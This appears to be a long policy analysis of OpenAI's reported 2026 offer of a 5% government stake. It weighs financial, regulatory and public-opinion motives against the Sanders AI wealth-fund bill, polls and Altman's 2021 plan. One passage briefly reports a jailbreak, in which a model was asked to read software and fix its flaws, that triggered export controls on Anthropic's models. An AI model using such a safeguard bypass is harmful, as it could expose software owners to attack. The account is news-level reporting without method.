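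Friar withdrew the remark almost at once. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" and that her choice of word had "muddied the point", according to The Blaze, a conservative news site. She said she had meant that the private sector and government both had a part in building up American industry. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, answered the next morning that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and that others would replace any that failed. On 7 November unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

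The episode shows that OpenAI's finance chief had at least thought about government support for its borrowing. But a 5% stake is very different from a guarantee. If OpenAI had failed, the government could have lost the value of its shares, but it would not have owed the company's debts. It would also have lost no invested money, because the shares would have been a gift.

The stake also would not have given officials much financial reason to rescue OpenAI. If the government had given the company $10 billion and its value had risen by the same amount, the government's 5% would have gained only $500 million. To recover its money, the government would have needed a much larger share. It acquired shares that large through its rescues in the 2008 financial crisis, ending up with about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors.

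Political pressure for a rescue might have been greater if citizens had owned the shares through a fund or their children's accounts, since voters would have lost money in a collapse. But a loss of about $125 per person would have been a weak argument for spending tens of billions of dollars. The damage to OpenAI's lenders, suppliers and data-centre partners would have been a better argument, and that damage would have been just as great without a government stake.

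In August 2026 Tan called Lutnick before announcing that Intel, which the government partly owned, would sell $15 billion of new shares. Lutnick approved, but the government bought none and accepted that its percentage would fall, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). This shows that owning shares does not commit the government to buying more, although Intel did not need rescuing and officials might act differently in a crisis.

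### The risk of a political shareholder

A government stake can also put investors off. Intel's shares fell 7% on 20 August 2025, while officials were discussing the deal. Ballesteros attributed this to concern about government interference in private companies. The fall was small compared with later gains, but it shows that investors did not immediately see the government as a valuable partner.

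Intel warned in its August filing that foreign countries might impose new restrictions on a company partly owned by the US government. In 2024, 76% of its revenue came from abroad. It also warned that potential partners might avoid deals with it, that a court, Congress or a later administration might decide the transaction had been unlawful, and that there might be "adverse reactions" from investors. Companies list risks broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings were not predictions, but OpenAI would probably have needed similar ones in its IPO prospectus.

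The offer carried a legal risk. Patterson mentioned a lawsuit brought on the grounds that the government needs authorisation from Congress to own part of a company like Intel. According to Roytburg, the Development Finance Corporation is the only agency holding stakes that has clear legal authority to own shares. A company trying to reassure investors before an IPO would not normally risk a dispute over whether one of its largest shareholders could legally own its shares.

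Investors would also have had to consider when the government might sell. Patterson pointed out that a sale would lower the price, because other investors would take it as a bad sign. Jonathan Hillman, the CFR fellow who runs the deal tracker, agreed that officials were giving very little thought to how they would exit their investments.

This could have been a particular problem for OpenAI. If it had sold the same proportion of its shares in an IPO as Anthropic did, the government would have owned almost as many shares as all the new public investors combined. The government could have reduced the danger by promising to hold its shares for several years, but that would also have delayed payments to citizens while OpenAI was making losses.

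Some commentators objected to the political control that might follow. In *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the plan "a troubling move" that would give the government more control over a leading technology sector. R Street is a think tank that favours free markets, and his objection was about policy rather than the value of OpenAI's shares. Mallaby also acknowledged that a government that intervenes unpredictably makes business riskier for investors in general.

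The investors who spoke to Axios in July were not reassured. They thought the offer looked like a "PR stunt" meant to suggest that the public could benefit from AI at a time when it threatened people's jobs, and none of them said it made OpenAI a safer investment. But no analyst or investor appears to have estimated how much a government stake would lower OpenAI's valuation, so any such drop is as speculative as the contracts that Mallaby expected.

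### Hillman's "political insurance"

Hillman joined Patterson and Mallaby on the podcast and suggested two tests for a government investment: whether the company works in a strategically important field, and whether private investors are providing too little money. He thought quantum computing passed both tests, because a hostile country could use it to break the encryption that protects phones and banks, and investors can't be sure when it will work. Mallaby doubted that money was short, since Google's parent was already spending nearly a billion dollars a year on it.

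Hillman did not give a verdict on OpenAI in the episode, but the company does not appear to meet all of his tests. AI is strategically important, but private investors were already putting enormous sums into it. Even if Mallaby was right that OpenAI was short of money, that would have been one company's problem rather than a failure of private investors to fund AI.

According to Patterson, Hillman said in an earlier interview that a stake in OpenAI would be more like "political insurance" than industrial policy. This explanation fits the offer better than Mallaby's because it does not require the government to find OpenAI customers or prefer it to Anthropic. OpenAI would have given up shares to reduce the risk of government decisions that would hurt it, such as delays to its new models.

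## Was the offer meant to ease government control of OpenAI's models?

When the *FT* reported on the 5% stake on 2 July 2026, OpenAI was limiting its newest model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies at the Trump administration's request. In June the administration had also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, which became available again on 1 July.

Some outlets took the "political obstacles" in the *FT*'s report to mean the government's control over new models. The Chinese business news service Caixin titled its article *OpenAI提议向美国政府出让5%股份 以期缓解监管压力* (2026), which translates roughly as "OpenAI offers the US government 5% of its shares in the hope of easing regulatory pressure". The article's summary describes the restrictions on both companies. Tom's Hardware also mentioned the GPT-5.6 delay in its headline, but only as something that had happened days earlier.

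The restrictions gave OpenAI a strong reason to want the administration's goodwill. But Altman first pitched the stake in early 2025, long before the restrictions existed, and no public source links the offer to any decision about GPT-5.6.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Export controls are laws that let the government stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreigners. On 12 June, the US government used them to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls on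 an AI model.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

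Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting the company. They called the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model that writes secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). If they were right, the government could have objected to OpenAI's models on the same grounds.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

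Lutnick's letter to Anthropic left the threat in place. In the letter, as quoted by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *奥特曼撒谎？* (2026), he reserved the right to change what he had permitted if circumstances changed. He also noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases for these models.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's restrictions began as a request. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers would give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials were still designing the system when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6.

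The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told employees on 24 June that agreeing was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, The Information reported.

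The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI sent the government the names of customers, and officials gave feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Quartz (2026) pointed out that this went further than the executive order, which had asked companies only to let agencies check their models.

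OpenAI complied with the arrangement but complained about it in public. In the post announcing the preview, it wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Altman said the process was not quite "optimal". A person familiar with the company's thinking told WIRED that OpenAI was unhappy but believed the delay and the approval process were temporary (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). That belief weakens the case for a regulatory motive, because a company that expects a problem to pass within weeks has little reason to give up 5% of its shares permanently to solve it.

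Critics worried more about how officials made their decisions than about how long any one delay lasted. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country now had an "informal" licensing system with no consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune it was effectively a "backdoor licensing regime". The government had published no criteria, and companies had no clear way to appeal a decision.

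Goodwill matters more under a system like that, where officials decide case by case and good relations could speed up a release or turn a ban into a request. If the rules were written down, a developer could run the required tests and release its model whether or not the president liked its chief executive. The value of goodwill is the best reason to think that OpenAI might have wanted the government as a shareholder in the summer of 2026.

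### What a delay costs

A developer can't sell a model that the government keeps off the market, but it still has to pay for the staff and data centres behind it and may lose customers to a rival. From 1 to 8 July, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 again while GPT-5.6 remained restricted, so the *FT*'s report appeared when OpenAI was at a disadvantage.

Customers wanted the model. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, had tested it early and wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" when he lost access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says Demand For ChatGPT's New Sol Model is Surging* (2026) reported that less than a week after the full release, demand for Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, was surging and OpenAI was concerned about capacity. Limited capacity could have kept OpenAI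 from serving everyone if it had launched earlier, so the delay may have cost it less than the demand suggests.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost sales. It took in about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or $74 million a day. If GPT-5.6 would have immediately raised revenue by 10%, the 13 days between the preview and the full release cost OpenAI roughly $100 million, or just under 0.25% of the $42.6 billion gift.

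Repeated delays would cost much more. Suppose OpenAI released six major models a year, the government held each one back for two weeks, and OpenAI lost a tenth of its revenue during each delay. Annual revenue would fall by about 2.3%. If the company's value fell in proportion, its owners would lose about $20 billion, less than half the cost of the gift. The owners would break even only if each delay lasted about 30 days and the stake prevented all of them.

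The executive order allows up to 30 days of early access, so it could have delayed a release by that long. But a developer could spend much of that time on its own final tests, as OpenAI did during the preview. Giving away 5% of the company to release models a week or two sooner therefore makes little sense. The offer is easier to explain as insurance against an order like the one Anthropic received, which could have taken OpenAI's best model off the market indefinitely.

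Anthropic kept growing despite that order. Its two newest models were unavailable for almost three weeks, yet its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and rose another 47% in the third. Customers could still use its older models. A ban of many months might have been far more damaging, because competitors would have had time to release something better.

### A risk that the prospectus has to disclose

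After the June order, an AI developer clearly had to describe the government's power over new models as a risk in its S-1. Roytburg wrote on 16 June that investors now had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion reflected the possibility that officials would switch off its flagship product overnight.

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that Anthropic and the administration would soon reconcile, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". She added that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The government restricted GPT-5.6 ten days later.

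In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors about the export controls and warned that the government could take similar action again, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also described an earlier dispute, in which Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses" from these events and of damage to its reputation with customers and investors, whatever the final outcome.

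OpenAI submitted its own draft four days before the order against Anthropic, so that draft cannot have covered the order or the GPT-5.6 delay. A later version will almost certainly have to mention both.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the order reduced the chance of Anthropic pricing its IPO by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected regulators to examine the new risk closely, and said one more round of questions could push the listing into 2027. It did not expect weak demand for the shares to be the main problem.

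Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 55% above the price investors had paid in May. Investors accepted the risk once Anthropic had disclosed it. OpenAI could not have known this in early July, when the controls had only just ended, so Altman could reasonably worry about the risk to OpenAI's own IPO.

Government ownership would have reduced that risk only in part. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake before the IPO could ease investors' concerns about American regulation. But he expected other countries to demand similar arrangements as a condition of entering their markets, according to CTV News. He also thought business customers in Europe and Asia would ask whether American AI companies were still neutral and whether their data was safe.

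### "Political move" or bribe?

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer was a "political move", the most direct accusation by an OpenAI investor. Axios called the government one of the AI developers' biggest hurdles and wrote that it was unclear what a stake would achieve apart from bringing the developers closer to the government.

This investor knew what would matter to shareholders, and would have lost money on both companies if each had given away 5%. But the remark was an opinion about how the plan looked, and the investor did not claim to have heard Altman or any official discuss trading shares for faster releases.

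The next day, SiliconANGLE's weekly review of technology news, *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (2026), reported a harsher description of the offer: "Some call it a bribe to the Trump administration for favorable treatment." It did not say who. The writer suggested that "bribe" might be too harsh, but objected that "this is the same administration that's regulating it" and thought the plan would probably fail anyway.

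A bribe usually enriches the official who makes the decision. Under OpenAI's plan, the shares would have gone into a fund for citizens, not to Trump or Lutnick. OpenAI had also publicly supported such a fund in April. Nobody has produced evidence that it asked for a particular decision in return for its shares, and without such a request the offer is hard to call a bribe.

But politicians can benefit from public money without keeping any of it. A president who sent every household a payment from AI companies could expect some gratitude from voters at the next election, and Trump had said he thought people would like AI better if they shared in it. The investor's phrase is therefore more accurate than SiliconANGLE's. OpenAI would have been offering the administration a popular achievement when the company needed its cooperation.

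新智元 saw the offer as a way to control the regulator. It compared the shares to the Trojan horse and cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and bend it to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. In 新智元's view, Altman wanted to turn the government from a referee into a shareholder with the same interests as OpenAI. The article cited no one who knew Altman's intentions, but a government with a financial interest in a company it regulates has a real conflict of interest even if nobody planned it.

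### The regulator as shareholder

If OpenAI had given the government a 5% stake, officials who held back one of its models could have lowered the value of a public asset. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the public fund about $426 million. Axios pointed out that the government would have had "a vested interest" in such decisions. In June, WinBuzzer had reported a similar warning from experts that ownership could blur the government's roles as shareholder and regulator.

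The problem would have been most obvious at the Commerce Department. It had imposed the export controls on Anthropic, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6. Lutnick ran the department, had negotiated the Intel stake and favoured a state-owned fund for AI shares. If he had controlled that fund, he would have been responsible for both raising the value of OpenAI's shares and restricting its products.

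Including every leading developer would have stopped the government from favouring OpenAI for financial reasons, but it would have made the government more biased towards leniency with the whole industry. With 5% of each company, it would have lost money whenever it restricted any leading model. That leniency could be dangerous if a model really did make it easier to attack banks or power stations.

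The financial temptation should not be exaggerated, however. The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, which has long given it a larger interest in their success than a 5% stake would, yet regulators still fine and restrict profitable companies. A stake would add a single asset with a visible price, especially after an IPO, when newspapers could report how much a regulator's decision had cost the public.

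Part-owners don't always protect a company. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable and reported it to the White House, which led to the export controls. Some reports suggested that they told Anthropic first. Amazon had mixed interests because it also sells competing models. A government with a stake in OpenAI would too, since it is also responsible for national security.

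Congress could have reduced the conflict by giving the shares to independent trustees and barring the officials who test AI models from having any say over the shares. But the better these safeguards worked, the less influence OpenAI could have expected to gain from its gift. A public request from OpenAI for such safeguards would have been good evidence against a regulatory motive, but no such request appears in the published accounts of its plan.

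### What came first

The order of events counts against the GPT-5.6 delay as the original motive:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump cancels a rule requiring AI companies to give safety test results to the government |
| Early 2025 | Altman first pitches a government stake to Trump |
| February 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access |
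| 4 June | NOTUS reveals talks between officials and AI companies about shares |
| 12 June | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved companies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic |
| 2 July | The *FT* reports that OpenAI has discussed a 5% stake |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

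Altman made his first pitch as the new administration was loosening its rules. On its first day in office, it had dropped the testing requirement inherited from President Joe Biden, which it considered too burdensome. OpenAI had little reason to fear federal control of its models in early 2025, so that fear is unlikely to have given Altman the idea.

The June restrictions can't have started the talks about shareholdings, because officials and AI companies had already discussed the idea by 4 June, more than a week before the order against Anthropic and three weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview. The restrictions may have made OpenAI keener to continue the talks. The *FT* did not report when anyone first mentioned 5%, so the figure may have come before or after 12 June.

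OpenAI had earlier reasons to worry about the administration's power. In March, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Altman answered questions on X while OpenAI was renegotiating its own terms with the Pentagon. He said the government's treatment of Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). If he believed that, he could have wanted better protection even before anyone restricted GPT-5.6.

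In the same exchange, Altman gave a principled reason for siding with the government. He wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government, and argued that elected governments should have authority over unelected private companies. Both a public stake and his acceptance of a delay he disliked fit that belief. But he was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so his deference also helped OpenAI's business.

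### How GPT-5.6 was released

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wide release. Late that night the company announced a launch for 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the decision followed further testing by the Commerce Department's centre and meetings with officials. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

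A White House official objected to the words "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decided when to release their models. Trump's order of 2 June does forbid compulsory licensing, as the official pointed out, but OpenAI had seen the same government force Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before the preview. 新智元 compared the arrangement to Japan's "voluntary" limits on car exports to the United States in 1981, which Japan accepted because it feared that Washington would pass something harsher.

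Altman discussed the release on CNBC on 9 July. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He did not describe the changes. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go much more smoothly.

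Lutnick and Bessent were also the two cabinet members with whom Altman had reportedly discussed the stake. This is the closest connection between the stake and the release, and one conversation could easily have influenced the other. But the overlap has an ordinary explanation, since Lutnick's department tested the models and both men had plans for how the government should hold AI shares. Altman drew no link between the stake and the release in the CNBC interview, where he also disputed the accuracy of reports about the 5% offer.

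No other public source reports, from direct knowledge, a link between the offer and the release. Accounts of the release attribute it to testing, meetings and changes that OpenAI made, and the government allowed it without any agreement on shares. There is no evidence of an informal promise, though one could have helped without appearing in the press.

Anthropic had reportedly never discussed equity with the government, yet it began restoring access to its models eight days before GPT-5.6's public release, after adding cybersecurity safeguards. The two cases differ because Anthropic had faced a legal ban and OpenAI an informal request. But Anthropic was in a worse position with the administration and still resolved its problem through technical work and negotiation, without offering any shares.

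OpenAI also had its own reasons to release some models gradually. On 1 September it announced that its next model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release Astra widely but to let only trusted testers use the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first.

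## Was the offer meant to calm public anger about AI?

OpenAI said it offered the stake because the public should share in the wealth AI creates. Altman had argued for something similar since 2021, so he did not invent the idea for the IPO. Some investors nevertheless thought he was trying to improve the industry's image while people feared for their jobs. A related suspicion is that OpenAI hoped giving up a small stake voluntarily would keep the government from taking a much larger one, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of every big AI company.

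### The case for making citizens shareholders

Most people live mainly on wages. If AI does more of their work, some of the money employers now spend on wages will go to the owners of AI systems. Mallaby said on the podcast he hosts with Patterson that the richest 1% of Americans hold nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half hold about 2.5%. Unless more people become owners, that gap could widen even while the economy grows quickly.

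Shares suit this problem because nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace. If it replaces many, AI companies will probably earn enormous profits, and the public's shares will be valuable when people most need the money. If it replaces few, the shares will pay little, but most people will still have their wages. A government that promised everyone a fixed sum would have to guess which would happen.

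The protection is imperfect, however. Fierce competition could make AI so cheap that it replaces workers without making its developers rich. Patterson pointed out that a fund must either pay everyone, including people whose jobs are safe, or decide who has lost work because of AI. She added that such funds usually take years to grow, so the money could arrive long after the job losses.

### Altman's 2021 plan

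In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero, and that most people would end up worse off unless governments adapted. He published it 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The annual 2.5% tax on large companies, paid in shares, was one part of his plan. Landowners would also pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash each year, and an American Equity Fund would distribute money and shares to every citizen over 18.

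Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with American companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in value, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the taxes. That leaves $136 trillion. Dividing 2.5% of that among 250 million adults gives $13,600 each.

The stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026 was much smaller:

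| | Altman's 2021 plan | The 2026 offer, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Large companies of every kind, and landowners | OpenAI and other leading American AI developers |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Amount | 2.5% of each company's value every year | 5% of each company, once |
| What people would receive | Cash and shares | Payments from a fund, or shares in children's accounts |

If a company paid the annual tax by issuing new shares worth 2.5% of its value, its original owners would have given up 22% of it after ten years and half after about 27. Under Altman's plan, OpenAI's owners would therefore have given up over a generation the half of the company that Sanders now wants to take at once.

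Altman softened the plan. The full rate would have applied only after the US economy had grown by 50%, and he suggested a constitutional amendment to limit how far politicians could raise it. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could have let the tax build up for a few years until they went public. OpenAI would now qualify for that delay, and at its March 2026 valuation, one year's tax at the full rate would have been $21.3 billion.

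This history is good evidence that Altman believed in shared ownership before OpenAI had an IPO to protect or Trump had returned to office, but it doesn't explain the terms of the 2026 offer. Between 2021 and 2026, the proposal shrank from a permanent tax to a single gift, while OpenAI became one of the companies that would have to pay the tax. A less selfish explanation for the change is that a company can volunteer shares but can't pass a tax, although even the gift might have needed approval from Congress.

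In the essay, Altman also treats generosity and political calm as connected aims. He wrote that sharing the wealth would make society "much less divisive" and that politicians who adopted the plan early would become "enormously popular". A plan can be meant both to calm people and to help them, provided the help is large enough to matter.

### How worried Americans were

The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June, days before the *FT* reported on the stake. It asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Some 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, and 5% expected more. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

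Other pollsters got similar results. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs available, without naming a period, and 65% chose "decrease". In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

These polls measured worry rather than anger, and general worry about AI was not new. In June 2026, 52% of respondents told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, the same share as in 2023. The recent increase was among adults under 30, from 39% in 2024 to 55%, as McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

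Some people were also openly hostile. Someone attacked Altman's home in April (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*). Students booed graduation speakers who talked about AI, and residents across the country opposed new data centres (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*).

Altman could have had public opinion in mind when he first pitched the stake, because many Americans were already uneasy about AI. By August 2024, several months before the pitch, about half were more concerned than excited about it, and nearly two-thirds expected it to lead to fewer jobs. Competition from Anthropic and the government's restrictions on new models fit the timing less well, since both became serious only after the pitch.

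### The "PR stunt" reading

Nolan made a more measured version of the "PR stunt" argument in June, weeks before investors gave theirs to Axios. She wrote that giving away a small stake before the IPO would cost OpenAI relatively little and win it a lot of political goodwill while people were anxious about their jobs.

Altman was certainly thinking about public opinion. The week he met Sanders, he told reporters that people could like using AI and "also have anxiety about what it's going to do for the future". He thought AI had affected jobs less than many in his field expected, but said he understood why students were worried.

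OpenAI's behaviour doesn't look much like a publicity campaign, though. A company looking for quick credit would normally announce its gift, but OpenAI pitched the stake privately and didn't offer any shares when it promoted the wealth fund in April.

### What 5% would pay each person

The $42.6 billion stake was worth only about $125 per US resident. If the fund earned and paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $1.7 billion annually, or about $5 per person and $20 for a family of four.

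That is far too little to replace a lost wage. Alaska's fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. A fund earning a 4% return would need $8.5 trillion to pay every US resident that much. If its only asset were a 5% stake in OpenAI, the company would have to be worth $170 trillion, about 200 times its March valuation.

The payouts would be larger if more companies took part. Mallaby imagined the government taking 5% of the 12 biggest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, and dividing the shares among citizens under 18. He calculated that each would get a one-time sum of a little under $20,000. If the shares were divided among all residents instead, each would get roughly $4,300, or about $170 a year at 4%. Mallaby did not think even the larger sum would be enough for someone whose career prospects AI had badly damaged.

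So the gift was a poor answer to the problem OpenAI gave as its reason for offering it. It makes more sense as a first step. OpenAI could have shown that it was one by proposing a way for the public's share to grow, but none of the press accounts mentions such a proposal.

### Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including those that run AI data centres, make the chips for them or build advanced robots. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public would own half of only those operations.

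Each company would double its number of shares and give all the new ones to the government. At OpenAI's March valuation, the government's half would be worth $426 billion, ten times as much as the 5% gift.

The bill's tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. For every share OpenAI sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the fund. This would be especially hard on OpenAI because it pays for its losses by selling equity.

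A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. These directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The government would receive half of every class of stock, so the OpenAI Foundation might have to share its special power to appoint directors. Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the public would have received money and might have had no votes.

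Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year if it distributed 5% of its value. The table compares the two plans at a 4% return, assuming in the second row that every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of half:

| Fund's holding | Total value | Per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
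|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |

The payments Sanders proposes are uncertain too. His bill would not require the fund to sell shares to pay people, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends, and OpenAI has no profits to distribute. When reporters asked about unprofitable companies, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *Make AI work for ordinary people*). He added that the public couldn't lose money on shares it had not bought.

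### Could 5% have headed off something larger?

A modest voluntary gift of shares might have weakened support for a compulsory transfer. Politicians could have told voters that the public already owned part of the AI industry, and companies could have argued that taking more would be unfair. Chivers wrote on the day of the *FT*'s report that the stake could "head off public blowback against the sector".

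Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and armed forces. On 10 June he predicted that AI companies would be fully nationalised and said that within two years people would ask Sanders, "you only want 50%?" (The Next Web, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, 2026). Karp said he had been warning AI executives privately for six months, and complained to another interviewer that too many of them thought nationalisation could never happen in America, Lichtenberg reported.

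Karp's June remarks were about Sanders's 50%, although The Next Web later wrote that he had argued OpenAI's 5% would look modest beside Sanders's plan. The 5% figure did not become public until three weeks after he spoke. His prediction is only one executive's opinion, but it shows that people at the top of the industry were discussing the danger. Neither article says that Altman was among those he warned.

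Polling made the danger look more real. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support reached 81% among people aged 18 to 29, and 48% of Republicans backed the idea even when it was linked to Sanders.

The question's wording probably increased support. According to Schena (2026) in Fortune, it described a sovereign wealth fund as a way to provide "long-term savings and economic stability". People might have answered differently if it had mentioned lower returns for pension funds that own technology shares. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* also lists the wording among the objections to the result, along with property rights and the risk of discouraging investment.

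Even so, the bill itself was a weak reason to give away 5% of OpenAI unless the company thought the bill had at least a one-in-ten chance of passing. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Munis judged it unlikely to become law. OpenAI had better reason to fear a milder law with more support. For example, a one-in-four chance of a 20% levy would have had the same expected cost as giving away the 5% stake.

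The gift could also have encouraged larger demands, because OpenAI would have conceded that the public deserves part of these companies, leaving only the amount to argue about. Sanders was already using OpenAI's ideas this way in his bill, which quotes the company's Public Wealth Fund proposal as evidence that industry leaders support a fund, and also cites proposals by Anthropic and Elon Musk.

Altman's meeting with Sanders is consistent with the pre-emption theory but does not prove it. Cappelletti and Kim reported that Altman asked for the meeting, rejected the 50% figure and offered to work with Sanders to promote the general idea. OpenAI was preparing its own policy framework at the time, according to Semafor. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had not committed to a public share large enough to influence companies' decisions. Altman would have behaved this way if he wanted to replace a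 dangerous bill with a harmless one, but also if he sincerely wanted public ownership and thought 50% was too much.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have said publicly that the stake was meant to prevent a larger levy. Sanders's bill can't have been the original reason for the offer, since Altman first pitched the stake more than a year before the bill. The bill may have given him a reason to press harder in June 2026, when he could present 5% as the moderate choice.

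### The case for a tax

Some critics wanted the public to get money from AI companies without owning stakes in them. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, wrote on X, "JUST. TAX. THEM." Axios listed several ways to do it, including a share of companies' pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. In 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had suggested taxing robots.

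Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made the fullest argument for a tax in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They supported Senator Sanders's aims but thought that a government with AI shares would want to remove regulations and encourage people to use AI whether or not it was good for them. They compared this with Norway, where they believed the state's dependence on oil companies had held back action on climate change. They preferred to raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centres use, and to have public institutions build AI models that compete with private ones.

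Altman had taken the opposite view in 2021. He argued that companies can hide profits or move them abroad, and that a tax paid in shares gives citizens, investors and companies the same interest in a rising share price. Nathan Sanders and Schneier objected to that shared interest. Altman had acknowledged the danger, writing that strong government leadership would have to balance the desire for higher share prices against protecting the environment and human rights.

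Nathan Sanders and Schneier also argued that AI billionaires might welcome public ownership because they expect every dollar of stock they give up to bring back more than a dollar in favourable policies. They cited no private evidence of this and were writing before the 5% figure emerged. But the incentive they described is real, and a tax wouldn't create it so directly.

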